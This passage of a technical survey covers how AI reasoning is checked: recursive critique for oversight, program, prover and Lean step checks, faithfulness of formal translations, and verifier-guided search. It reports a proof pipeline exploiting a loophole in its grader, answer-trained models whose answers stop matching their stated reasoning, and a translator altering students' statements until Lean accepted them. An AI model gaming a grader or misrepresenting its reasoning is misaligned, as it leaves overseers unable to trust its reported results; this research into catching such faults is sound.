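Dang and colleagues call this a *cognitive well*. They cite an earlier pipeline that used the same model to write and grade proofs. On 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems, the pipeline's grader gave one of its solutions full marks five times in a row. A separate grader with access to a human solution judged most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the pipeline grader's instructions that the solutions had come to exploit.

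To remedy this, they take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model as a new problem. One copy tries to prove the claim and another tries to prove its negation, without seeing the argument that made the claim look plausible. If the second copy proves the negation, the model can abandon the original approach. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the whole pipeline scored 87.6% on the same 30 problems, at about $9 per problem. But the fresh copies have the same training, so this can't remove every shared fault.

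DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a single model to write and check its contest proofs. Experts agreed that the proofs that passed all 64 checks were correct, and the model usually identified the real errors in its unsuccessful proofs. This is good evidence that shared faults didn't spoil those results, but the three contests had only 24 problems in total.

### Who checks the checker?

A meta-verifier can make mistakes too, and so can any model added to check it. The usual reply is that checking gets easier with each added level. Finding the fault in a long proof may require understanding all of it, whereas checking the objection "4 × 3 is 12, not 14" requires one multiplication.

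Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 people on 64 school mathematics questions. People who answered directly were right 66.3% of the time. Those who compared two earlier answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who also saw two critiques of the answers were right 90.6% of the time. A majority vote over five direct answers, which took about the same effort, was right 81.8% of the time. Another level of criticism raised accuracy to 93.8%, a gain of only two more questions.

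AI models gained much less. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.7% when answering directly, 34.6% after one level of criticism and 35.9% after three. When both of the answers it compared were wrong, it found the right answer only about 1% of the time. The model is small and old by current standards, and its task was to choose an answer, not to judge a specific objection. The result still shows that adding levels doesn't help much if the model can't recognise the mistakes.

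A meta-verifier can examine errors that the verifier invents, because they appear in its written analysis, but not errors that the verifier misses. Under DeepSeek's instructions, the meta-verifier must treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the expert score penalises the verifier for missing them. Once automatic labels replace expert scores, a flawed proof receives a label of 1 if every check misses its errors.

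Repeated checks by the same model can catch errors that it misses some of the time, but not errors that it misses every time. Finding those requires a checker with different weaknesses, such as an expert, a separately trained model or a proof assistant like Lean.

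## Steps that a program can check

A program can judge a step only if it can find a definite claim in it and has a rule for deciding whether the claim is true. The program applies the same rule every time, so a calculator will reject 4 × 3 = 14 however confidently the step is written. A trained verifier can read ordinary prose, but the model that writes the steps can learn to fool it.

Lean is the strictest of these programs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean* that it has a small trusted *kernel*, which decides whether a proof is valid. Users can also export a proof and check it independently. Someone who relies on a Lean proof therefore has to trust a small amount of code rather than the language model that wrote the proof.

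### Chess claims checked by an engine

The simplest design makes the model state its claims in a fixed format. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) test their version, *verifiable process supervision*, on chess. They first fine-tune a model on 10,000 synthetic traces that use set phrases, so that a program can find each claim by its wording. Each trace compares up to three candidate moves and states, for each move, what it captures, whether it gives check or forces checkmate, how large an advantage it brings, the chance of winning and the likely continuation.

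Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(answer) + *λ* Σₖ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ,

where *r*ₖ is a score from 0 to 1 for claims of type *k*, the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1, and *λ* is 1 in the experiments. *R*(answer) is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move.

The program uses the rules of chess to check whether a move captures a piece or gives check. Because the rules don't determine the chance of winning, the program compares the model's claim about it with an estimate from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A claim within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure gets full credit, a claim 5 points away gets about half, and a claim 10 points away or a missing claim gets none. A further score, for consistency, depends on whether the model chose the move that its own trace gave the best chance of winning.

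During training, the weights shift towards the claims that the model gets wrong most often. The model soon learned to recognise checks on the king, and their weight fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05. Predicting the continuation remained hard, and its weight rose to 0.24. Because Kim and colleagues ran Stockfish on the positions in advance, the step checks added only about 3% to the training time.

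Qwen3-8B was tested on positions it had not seen in training. In this table, win-rate error is the average gap between the win rate stated in the trace and Stockfish's estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency | Captures identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.212 | 0.310 | 0.961 | 0.399 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer rewards | 0.534 | 0.452 | 0.721 | 0.215 |
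| Fine-tuning, then answer and step rewards | 0.536 | 0.218 | 0.978 | 0.615 |

Rewarding the steps made the traces much more accurate, but it made the model neither worse nor noticeably better at finding the best move.

The damage from answer rewards is harder to interpret, because Kim and colleagues count an omitted win rate as an error of 100 percentage points. The figure of 0.452 therefore mixes false claims with missing ones. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, answer rewards raised the error to the maximum of 1.0 and lowered consistency to 0, although the model still found the best move 54.6% of the time. That model had apparently stopped stating win rates, which makes its traces less useful to a reader without filling them with false claims.

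Kim and colleagues also trained a model with GPT-4o-mini scoring the traces instead of the program. Two other language models rated the resulting reasoning at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 and 3.5 for the model trained with the program. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini often wrote as if thinking out loud, and GPT-4o-mini may have scored this style as careful reasoning. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the program, because the raters were instructed to give credit for concrete evidence such as win rates, which the fixed format always requires.

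The researchers reordered the win rates in the trace to test whether the answer depended on them. The final move changed in 93.6% of positions for the model trained with step rewards and in 41.5% for the one trained on answers alone. This suggests the first model uses the win rates when it names its move. But it could still have chosen a move early, written the highest win rate beside it, and then read the move back from the text.

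### Checking arithmetic

The same method works on GSM8K word problems, where a program can evaluate each equation and compare the final answer with the trace's conclusion. Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

| Training | Right answers | True equations | Answer matches trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.446 | 0.638 | 0.821 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer rewards | 0.760 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
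| Fine-tuning, then answer and step rewards | 0.763 | 0.905 | 0.889 |

Answer rewards made the arithmetic slightly better here, although according to the paper's summary they made it worse. The arithmetic did get worse, from 0.669 to 0.618, in a version of the model that had not previously learned to reason at length.

The loss of consistency is clearer. After training on answers alone, 37.9% of the answers didn't match the trace's conclusion, but 24.0% were wrong, so at least 13.9% of all answers were right despite the mismatch. Unless the program misread those traces, the model was not simply copying its answers from its written conclusions.

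These checks still accept true equations that don't belong in the solution, such as 4 + 3 = 7 in working out Ana's change.

### Logical steps checked by a prover

Many steps are inferences, which a calculator can't check. A *prover*, a program that searches for formal proofs, can check an inference if the model states exactly what follows from what. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses this idea in a training method called PRoSFI. The questions come from ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles that gives every premise in both English and formal notation.

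One puzzle asks whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect. It gives these premises, along with an irrelevant one about somebody else:

- *h*₁: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- *h*₃: Hattie has moral courage.
- *h*₄: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model first reasons in prose, then lists its steps in a fixed format. Each step has an identifier, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, a conclusion and the name of a logical rule. The model writes the conclusions in formal notation, but in English its two steps are:

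| Identifier | Depends on | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Hattie stands up for her principles | Universal instantiation and modus ponens |
| h_goal_false | *h*₁, s1 | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect | Modus ponens |

*Universal instantiation* applies a statement about everyone to one person, and *modus ponens* derives "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The prover tries to derive each conclusion from its listed dependencies alone. A step may list at most four dependencies, which discourages the model from presenting a long argument as a single step.

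The rewards are:

- **1** if the answer is right and the prover verifies every step
- **0.3** if the answer is right but at least one step fails
- **0.1** if the answer is wrong but the format is valid
- **0** if the format is invalid

The prover checks each step, but the whole trace gets a single reward. A trace with one bad step out of ten gets the same 0.3 as a trace with ten bad steps, and GRPO applies that reward to every token.

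Chen and colleagues had first asked their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow its prose with a complete Lean proof. Few of the proofs were valid, and those that were often consisted of a single command, such as "simp", which makes Lean simplify the goal automatically. Such a proof can establish that the conclusion is true without testing any of the model's own steps. PRoSFI requires much less of the model, which only has to state each conclusion formally while the prover finds the proof.

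The table compares the methods on ProverQA's hard problems and on a new set of harder ones. A trace counts as sound if its answer is right and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, detects no errors in the reasoning.

| Training | Hard: right answer | Hard: sound | Harder: right answer | Harder: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
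| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

Asking for complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness on the harder set of problems but raised both on the hard set. Chen and colleagues write that it lowered both, without limiting the claim to the harder set.

When training rewarded right answers, most of the model's right answers came with faulty reasoning. In one case, the model took "not self-centred" to mean "selfless", which the premises didn't support. The training puzzles have only two possible answers, true and false, so a bad argument has a good chance of reaching the right one. PRoSFI also helped on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, raising the share of sound traces from 47.94% to 80.94% on puzzles with eight people.

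The improvement is large, but the evidence for soundness is less rigorous than the prover's checks. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts with their own on ten traces from each of two methods. The verdicts were right for all ten traces from the model trained on answers, and slightly too strict for two of the ten from PRoSFI. Five of the PRoSFI traces contained an invalid deduction. Such errors can remain after training because the prover checks only the list of steps, which may leave out part of the prose reasoning.

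ProverQA also supplies the premises in formal notation, so the model never has to formalize the problem itself, as it would have to for most questions.

### Rewards for each step of a Lean proof

If the model writes only Lean, there is no prose for the formal steps to misrepresent. A Lean proof is usually a sequence of *tactics*, commands that each change what remains to be proved. When a proof fails, Lean reports which tactics caused errors. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn these reports into rewards:

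- Every tactic in an accepted proof gets 1.
- In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05.
- The first faulty tactic and all later ones get −0.1.

They subtract the share of attempts at the theorem that succeeded, then add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the first token of each tactic. That token usually names the command and so determines what kind of step comes next.

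If half the attempts succeed, a tactic in an accepted proof gets an extra 0.5, a valid tactic in a failed proof gets −0.55, and a faulty one gets −0.6. Training therefore still discourages valid tactics in failed proofs, almost as strongly as it discourages faulty ones. A valid tactic might not be worth encouraging anyway, since Lean accepts tactics that bring the proof no closer to its goal.

The gains were small. The prover STP-Lean originally solved 56.7% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems stated in Lean, with 64 attempts per problem. It solved about 57.9% after training on whole-proof verdicts alone, and 59.2% after training with tactic rewards as well. On ProofNet, which contains undergraduate mathematics, all three versions solved about 19%.

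Another experiment suggests that knowing where the error occurred helped little on MiniF2F. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, which removes the information about where the proof went wrong. The model still solved 58.7% of the problems with 64 attempts, and with 32 attempts it did slightly better than the full method (57.7% against 57.1%). Most of the gain on MiniF2F may have come from giving more weight to the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, knowing where the error occurred added about one percentage point.

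### Lean labels for proofs in prose

Lean can also help to train a verifier that never sees Lean code. *LeanPRM* describes a way to label the steps of written proofs without human annotators:

1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof, pairing each sentence with a Lean step. It doesn't see Lean's response, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The sentences before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones get "incorrect".
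3. A second model reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was at fault. It may repair the code once. It also discards proofs whose sentences and formal steps disagree.

After further filtering, this produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The researchers used them to train Qwen3-4B to read a proof in prose, write out its checks, label every step and give an overall verdict. The verdict makes up 30% of the reward and the step labels 70%. For a flawed proof, the step-label score is the share of correct steps the verifier accepts, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it rejects. If a proof has four correct steps followed by two incorrect ones, a verifier that rejects only the last step gets a step-label score of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If its verdict is also right, its total reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Accepting or rejecting every step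 would give a step-label score of 0.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in the same way on PRM800K's human labels. They also gave the task to four commercial models without training them for it.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, PRM800K labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
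| Qwen3-4B, Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs from the same pipeline, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether a verifier can find the first error. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench test how well it judges the whole proof.

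The verifier trained on Lean labels beat the one trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. The verifier trained on human labels did better on the fifth, ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble the ones in PRM800K. These results don't show that Lean's labels are better than human ones, because the two verifiers were also trained on different kinds of solutions. PRM800K contains mostly short solutions with a final answer, while the new data contain proofs, and that difference alone could explain much of the gain. Separating the effect of the labels from that of the data would require labeling the same proofs in another way and training a verifier on those labels.

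The commercial models scored well above the small verifier on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. The verifier scored within their range on PRMBench and LeanPRM-Bench, but it had an advantage on LeanPRM-Bench because it had learned the pipeline's labelling rules. For example, the pipeline labels the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect even if the step itself is true. All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs, in some cases because of rules like this.

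Better labelling of steps also helped only slightly in choosing proofs. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, the new verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

The labels contain many false alarms. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 read proofs from the unfiltered data without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Often the mathematics was sound and the Lean code was at fault, for instance by applying a rewriting rule backwards. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of these formal categories. Even in the two largest categories they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

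These rates are approximate because Claude Opus 5 can be wrong too. The difference between the two labels makes sense, since Lean accepts a step only if the model has written a valid proof of the formal statement. A rejected step may be false, or it may be true but the model failed to prove it.

### When the formal step says something else

A valid Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the model or person wrote. Suppose a trace says "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars", and a model translates this as 4 × 3 = 12. Lean can prove that immediately. But the formal statement doesn't mention pens, so the proof would still be valid if Ana had bought five pens and the original step were wrong.

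*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a mismatch of meaning from a mismatch of scope. The meaning changes if the translation drops an assumption, reverses an implication or weakens the conclusion. The scope changes if a written proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, but the prover goes straight from *a* to *c*. The prover has then confirmed *c* without checking either written step.

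*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates university students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, checks them, and explains the result in ordinary language. Experts reviewed the translations from 23 study sessions and found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect ones (about 19%).

Translation was therefore least reliable on the steps that most needed checking. In 12 cases, the system had corrected the student's mistake. For example, a student might leave out a transpose, so that two matrices had incompatible dimensions, and Lean would reject the statement as malformed. Despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, including any errors, the translating model would then revise the statement until Lean accepted it.

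When the translation was faithful, the system's mistakes were mostly rejections of correct steps. It rejected 40 of 1,020, either because its prover couldn't find a proof or because the student had left something unstated, such as the size of a matrix. Small error rates per step add up over a proof, and the system wrongly reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. It accepted only one incorrect step that it had translated faithfully, which Lean never checked because the system had classified the step as repeating a known fact.

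One remedy is to let people check the translation. LeanSide translates each formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the student's original wording, so any change in meaning should be visible. The students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, although none knew enough Lean to write the proofs themselves.

FaithSieve gives this job to a language model. It divides a proof into small steps, picks out the suspicious ones and translates them into Lean. Before the prover starts, the model compares each formal statement with the written step and calculates

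*S* = √(*S*(premises) · *S*(conclusion)) · *S*(overall),

where each part is between 0 and 1. *S*(overall) covers faults such as a reversed implication or a statement that has become trivial. If the translation keeps all the premises but its conclusion scores only 0.25, *S* can't be higher than 0.5. The system revises translations with low scores, and doesn't use them as evidence if they stay low.

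FaithSieve also counts a step as refuted only if its formal check proves the opposite or finds a counterexample. It does not treat a failed proof as evidence of a mistake, so the result is inconclusive if the prover runs out of time.

On 350 olympiad-style problems, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, 72.29% of the time when it judged the proofs directly. With FaithSieve, this rose to 81.43%. Some of the gain came from dividing up the proof, which raised accuracy to 75.71% without any formal checking. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the check that translated steps kept their meaning, accuracy fell to 70.86%, so formal proofs of badly translated steps can apparently make the results slightly worse than judging directly.

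The size of that effect is hard to reconcile with how many errors the check misses. Two experts reviewed 135 of the formal statements and found 20 that did not match the written step, 13 of which the check had accepted. Some of the 13 were trivial statements, which Lean can prove without establishing anything about the step. The experiment also reused stored results instead of rerunning the whole system, so the drop of more than ten points may not accurately measure the check's contribution.

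### Lean proofs of new mathematics

The same gap matters when AI systems produce new mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, each came with a Lean certificate and a walkthrough of the model's reasoning. A valid certificate doesn't guarantee that every step of the walkthrough is correct, because the two are separate texts.

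Suppose a manuscript written by an AI system contains a sign error. If the manuscript has no Lean proof, this is an ordinary mistake that Lean could have caught. If it has one, the wrong sign is probably in either the prose or the formal statement. If the error is in the prose, the formal theorem could still be true. An error in the formal statement means that Lean has correctly verified a different theorem from the one the manuscript was meant to prove.

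## Searching among partial solutions

A verifier usually judges a trace after the model has finished writing it. If it can also judge unfinished traces, a program can use its scores to decide which ones the model should continue. In this procedure, called *search*, the program asks the model for several possible next steps, scores each resulting partial trace, keeps only some of them and repeats. Unlike training against a PRM, search doesn't change the model. Unlike DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated refinement, which rewrites complete proofs, it works on partial traces.

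Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that best-of-N sampling finishes every attempt, even one with a mistake in its first line, and often samples the same correct opening steps again. A search avoids this wasted computation by stopping an attempt that looks bad and returning to an earlier partial trace that looks good.

### Beam search and tree search

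*Step-level beam search* is the simplest version. In the form that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe, the model writes *K* candidate first steps and the program keeps the *b* with the highest scores. The model then continues each of these in *K*/*b* ways, which gives *K* candidates again. The process ends with *b* complete traces. Suppose *K* is 4, *b* is 2, and the scorer correctly estimates the chance of working out Ana's change from each first step:

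| Candidate first step | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.875 | Yes |
| "Ana pays with 20 dollars" | 0.75 | Yes |
| 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.5 | No |
| 4 × 3 = 14 | 0.375 | No |

The model now writes two continuations of each kept step. The program never returns to dropped steps, so a scoring error at this point can be permanent. If the model wrote only one continuation of each trace, the program would have nothing to drop until the end, and beam search would become best-of-N. With *b* = 1, the program keeps only the highest-scoring step each time, which is called *greedy* search.

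*Tree of Thoughts*, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the language model itself to evaluate the partial traces. The program can extend all the surviving traces one step at a time, or follow one trace until it looks hopeless and then return to an earlier branch. Xiang and colleagues report that the method was nearly four times as efficient as sampling complete attempts on the Game of 24, a toy problem with short solutions in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

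*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is the method behind many game-playing programs. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, use a version that repeats four operations:

1. **Select** an unfinished trace by following promising branches from the start.
2. **Expand** it by sampling new next steps.
3. **Roll out** one of these to a complete solution and score the result.
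4. **Update** the average score and the number of visits for every step on the path.

Selection has to balance good branches against neglected ones. A common rule picks the branch with the largest

*Q* + *c* √(log *N* / *n*),

where *Q* is the branch's average score, *n* the number of visits to it, *N* the number of visits to all the branches at that point, and *c* a constant. Take *c* = 0.5 and two branches. The first has an average of 0.6 after 10 visits, and the second an average of 0.5 after 2. The rule gives them 0.85 and 1.06, so the program tries the second branch next. Unlike beam search, MCTS can come back to a branch that began badly. In this version it also needs scores only for complete solutions, which are easier to judge than partial ones.

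These searches take a lot of computation. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists this and the quality of the scores as the two main obstacles. It also notes that search can't run its steps in parallel as freely as independent sampling can.

### Search inside one trace

Reasoning models often do something similar without an outside program. They try an approach, reject it and go back, all in one continuous text.

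Xiang and colleagues argue that ordinary training text doesn't teach this, because published solutions leave out the failed attempts. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that pivots from point to point. Few contestants solved it, and most standard approaches fail, but the written solution takes only a few sentences and shows none of the exploration needed to find it. They propose running a search, writing all of it out as one text, including the dead ends, and fine-tuning a model on such texts before reinforcement learning. For Ana's change, the text might start with 4 + 3 = 7, followed by a note that the price is per pen and the correction 4 × 3 = 12.

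A model can also learn to backtrack without such examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to recheck its work and try alternatives during training that rewarded only its format and final answer.

Searching inside a trace has an advantage over beam search because the model can read its own failed attempts and avoid repeating them, whereas the branches of a beam search are separate texts. However, Xiang and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models often repeat steps with the same meaning.

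When a model searches within its own reasoning trace, the developer loses most of the control they would have if a program ran the search. With a program, the developer chooses the scorer and the number of candidates, and can record every candidate with its score, including the dropped ones. They can also add rules, such as dropping any step that fails a calculator check. Inside a trace, the model proposes, judges and abandons steps in the same stream of text. It produces no separate score that a developer could inspect or replace, and it may never write down the alternatives it passed over. The developer can still set a token budget, insert "Wait" or change the training reward, but none of these lets them choose which branch the model follows.

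Running a beam search over a reasoning model's steps restores some control, but a scorer that looks for errors may drop a trace before the model can correct itself.

### When search helps and when it loses

Search can improve on a single attempt. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, from mathematics to medicine. Keeping four traces and scoring 16 candidates at each step with a PRM raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2%, Llama's from 59.2% to 65.4% and Qwen's from 71.7% to 75.1%. When they instead scored candidates by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model's own predictions, Qwen's accuracy stayed level and the other two models lost 4 to 5 points, so the gain came from the PRM. The baseline was one sampled trace, so these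 results don't show that search beats best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

Yu and colleagues compared search with repeated sampling and found that search lost its advantage and then fell behind as the number of traces grew. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished trace was right. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search that finished one trace was over 20 points ahead of a single sample. Search was behind with 16 traces, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder problems of MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points with 32 traces.

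The comparison gave search an advantage, because search considered eight candidate steps for every trace it kept, while repeated sampling wrote each trace once. Search's deficit was also larger on harder problems, where it is supposed to help. However, the comparison measures coverage rather than the accuracy of a final choice, and coverage matters most when a checker such as Lean can recognise the right attempt among many.

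To find the cause, they sampled continuations of partial traces to check which were viable (could still lead to the right answer). In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search failed because the program discarded every viable trace among the candidates at some step. The scorers were small, and Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy labels weakened their PRM, so better scorers might discard fewer viable traces.

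Cinquin and colleagues used a stronger scorer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Zhang and colleagues' PRM, with a matching solver. They tested it on 23 sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, four traces kept | 71.9% |
| Majority vote over eight traces | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial trace | 46.0% |

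Beam search and MCTS were not significantly different from best-of-8, but generated considerably more text. Greedy search reached 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with 20, so choosing the highest-scoring step from more candidates didn't help either. At least one of the eight sampled traces was right on 79.8% of problems, so the solver often wrote a right answer that the PRM didn't select.

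They also found that the PRM's scores were less informative at earlier steps. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the last step and 0.37 ten steps earlier. They take this as evidence that the PRM estimates early steps poorly, but part of the decline would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is still partly undecided then. Whatever the cause, a search has to choose among partial solutions using these less informative early scores. The study covers only one pair of solver and scorer.

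Search can do much worse on questions unlike those the scorer was trained on. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and two scorers trained on mathematics. One estimates whether each step is correct, and the other the chance of reaching the right answer.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled trace | 70.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% |
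| Majority vote over 25 traces | 76.5% | 63.4% | 46.6% |
| Beam search by correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 31.1% |
| Beam search by chance of success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 49.9% |

On the science questions, beam search that selected traces by correctness scored 11 points lower than accepting a single trace. On a sample of 100 of these questions, its accuracy began to fall when the search grew to three traces with three candidates for each.

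Unfamiliar subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the other scorer was also trained only on mathematics and still beat the majority vote on both sets. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step can be correct without making progress. For example, a line that restates the question contains no error, so a search guided only by correctness may keep choosing such lines. Beam search guided by correctness also generated about 60% more text per question than beam search guided by the chance of success, which fits this explanation.

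### Why the highest score can mislead

A scorer may be right on average and still steer a search wrongly, because the top score tends to go to a candidate whose error was favourable. Suppose one viable prefix scores 0.7. A perfect scorer would give each of its rivals 0.4, but the actual scorer adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A rival then needs an error of more than 0.3, or two standard deviations, to come out ahead. For any one rival the chance is only 2.3%. For *m* rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is

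1 − 0.977^*m*,

which is about 7% with 3 rivals, 29% with 15 and 77% with 63. A trace also requires many choices. If a greedy search has to make ten such choices among 15 rivals each time, it gets all ten right about 3% of the time (0.71¹⁰).

Dalal and colleagues turn this effect into a limit on the number of candidates. If Δ is the true difference in quality between the right candidate and the wrong ones, and *σ* the noise in every score, their largest useful number is

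1 + exp(Δ²/2*σ*²).

In the example, Δ/*σ* is 2 and the limit is about 8. Above that limit, by their approximation, the highest-scoring wrong candidate should on average score higher than the right one.

Even then, search can still do better than sampling. With one viable candidate among 16, and noise in its score too, the viable one still scores highest about 59% of the time, while a random pick would find it one time in 16. More candidates from the same model should also include more viable ones. With 4 viable candidates among 64, one of them scores highest about 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, a larger pool does harm only if the number of viable candidates doesn't grow enough to match.

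A theorem from August 2026, in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, includes both groups of candidates. It makes these assumptions:

- Each score is the true value plus a fixed bias and random noise.
- The bias has a known limit, and the noise is normal and independent between candidates.
- Neither the limit on the bias nor the amount of noise increases as the trace gets longer.
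- The candidates include at least one viable prefix and at least one dead end.

Let there be *v* viable prefixes and *d* dead ends, and let *Γ* be the largest lead, including bias, that any viable prefix has over any dead end. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*, then for any cutoff *λ*, the probability that greedy search picks a dead end is at least

Φ(*λ*/*σ*)^*v* · [1 − Φ((*Γ* + *λ*)/*σ*)^*d*].

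The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix has noise above *λ*. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has enough noise to beat all the viable prefixes. With one viable prefix, 15 dead ends and *Γ*/*σ* = 2, the best choice of *λ* gives a lower bound of about 20% on the risk. The actual risk is about 41%, so the bound is valid but loose.

A second theorem also accounts for the chance that the model proposes no viable step, and shows how the risks compound over the trace. If every step carries a risk of at least 20%, a ten-step search succeeds at most 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The theorem assumes that individual scores do not become less reliable as the trace gets longer, so the total risk grows only because there are more steps.

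Both theorems assume that a solver cannot recover from a dead end. A reasoning model can often go back and correct a false step, so few of its partial traces are dead ends in this sense. The bound applies best to solvers that rarely correct themselves.

Keeping several traces helps a lot if the scoring errors are independent. In the example with 15 rivals, a search that keeps the top four loses the viable prefix only if at least four rivals outscore it, which happens about 0.03% of the time. But suppose the 15 rivals are rewordings of one wrong idea and all get the same error, so that either all of them outscore the viable prefix or none do. Unless the search keeps all 16 candidates, the risk of losing the prefix is then 2.3% at each step and 21% over ten steps. Shared errors are likely in practice, because a scorer that gives a step the wrong score will probably make the same mistake on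 its paraphrases.

### Keeping different candidates

*Maximin search*, from the same paper as the theorem, deals with shared errors directly. It chooses a set of traces that has high scores but isn't made up of near-copies, by maximising

(sum of the scores) − *B* √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ),

where the double sum runs over the chosen traces. *K*ᵢⱼ measures the similarity of traces *i* and *j*, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0, and *B* reflects how far the scorer might be wrong. The second term is the largest total error the set could have if similar traces get similar errors.

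For example, suppose *B* is 0.3 and the search keeps two traces. Two copies of one idea score 0.80 and 0.79, and an unrelated idea scores 0.70. Ordinary beam search keeps both copies. Maximin search values the two copies at 1.59 − 0.3√4 = 0.99, and the better copy plus the unrelated idea at 1.50 − 0.3√2 = 1.08, so it keeps the second pair.

The researchers tested it with two small solvers and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. On MATH-500, with a budget of 64 traces, ordinary beam search guided by the same PRM reached 76.6% accuracy with one solver and 66.4% with the other. The new method raised these to 78.8% and 70.2%, and added less than 1% to the running time. Best-of-64 reached 76.8% and 65.8%.

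The paper's headline gain of 17% to 35% is hard to reproduce from its main results, where the relative gains average about 3% to 28%, depending on the solver and the budget. The larger gains come mostly from AIME, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% means solving about two more problems out of 30. The gains on MATH-500 are smaller but more reliable.

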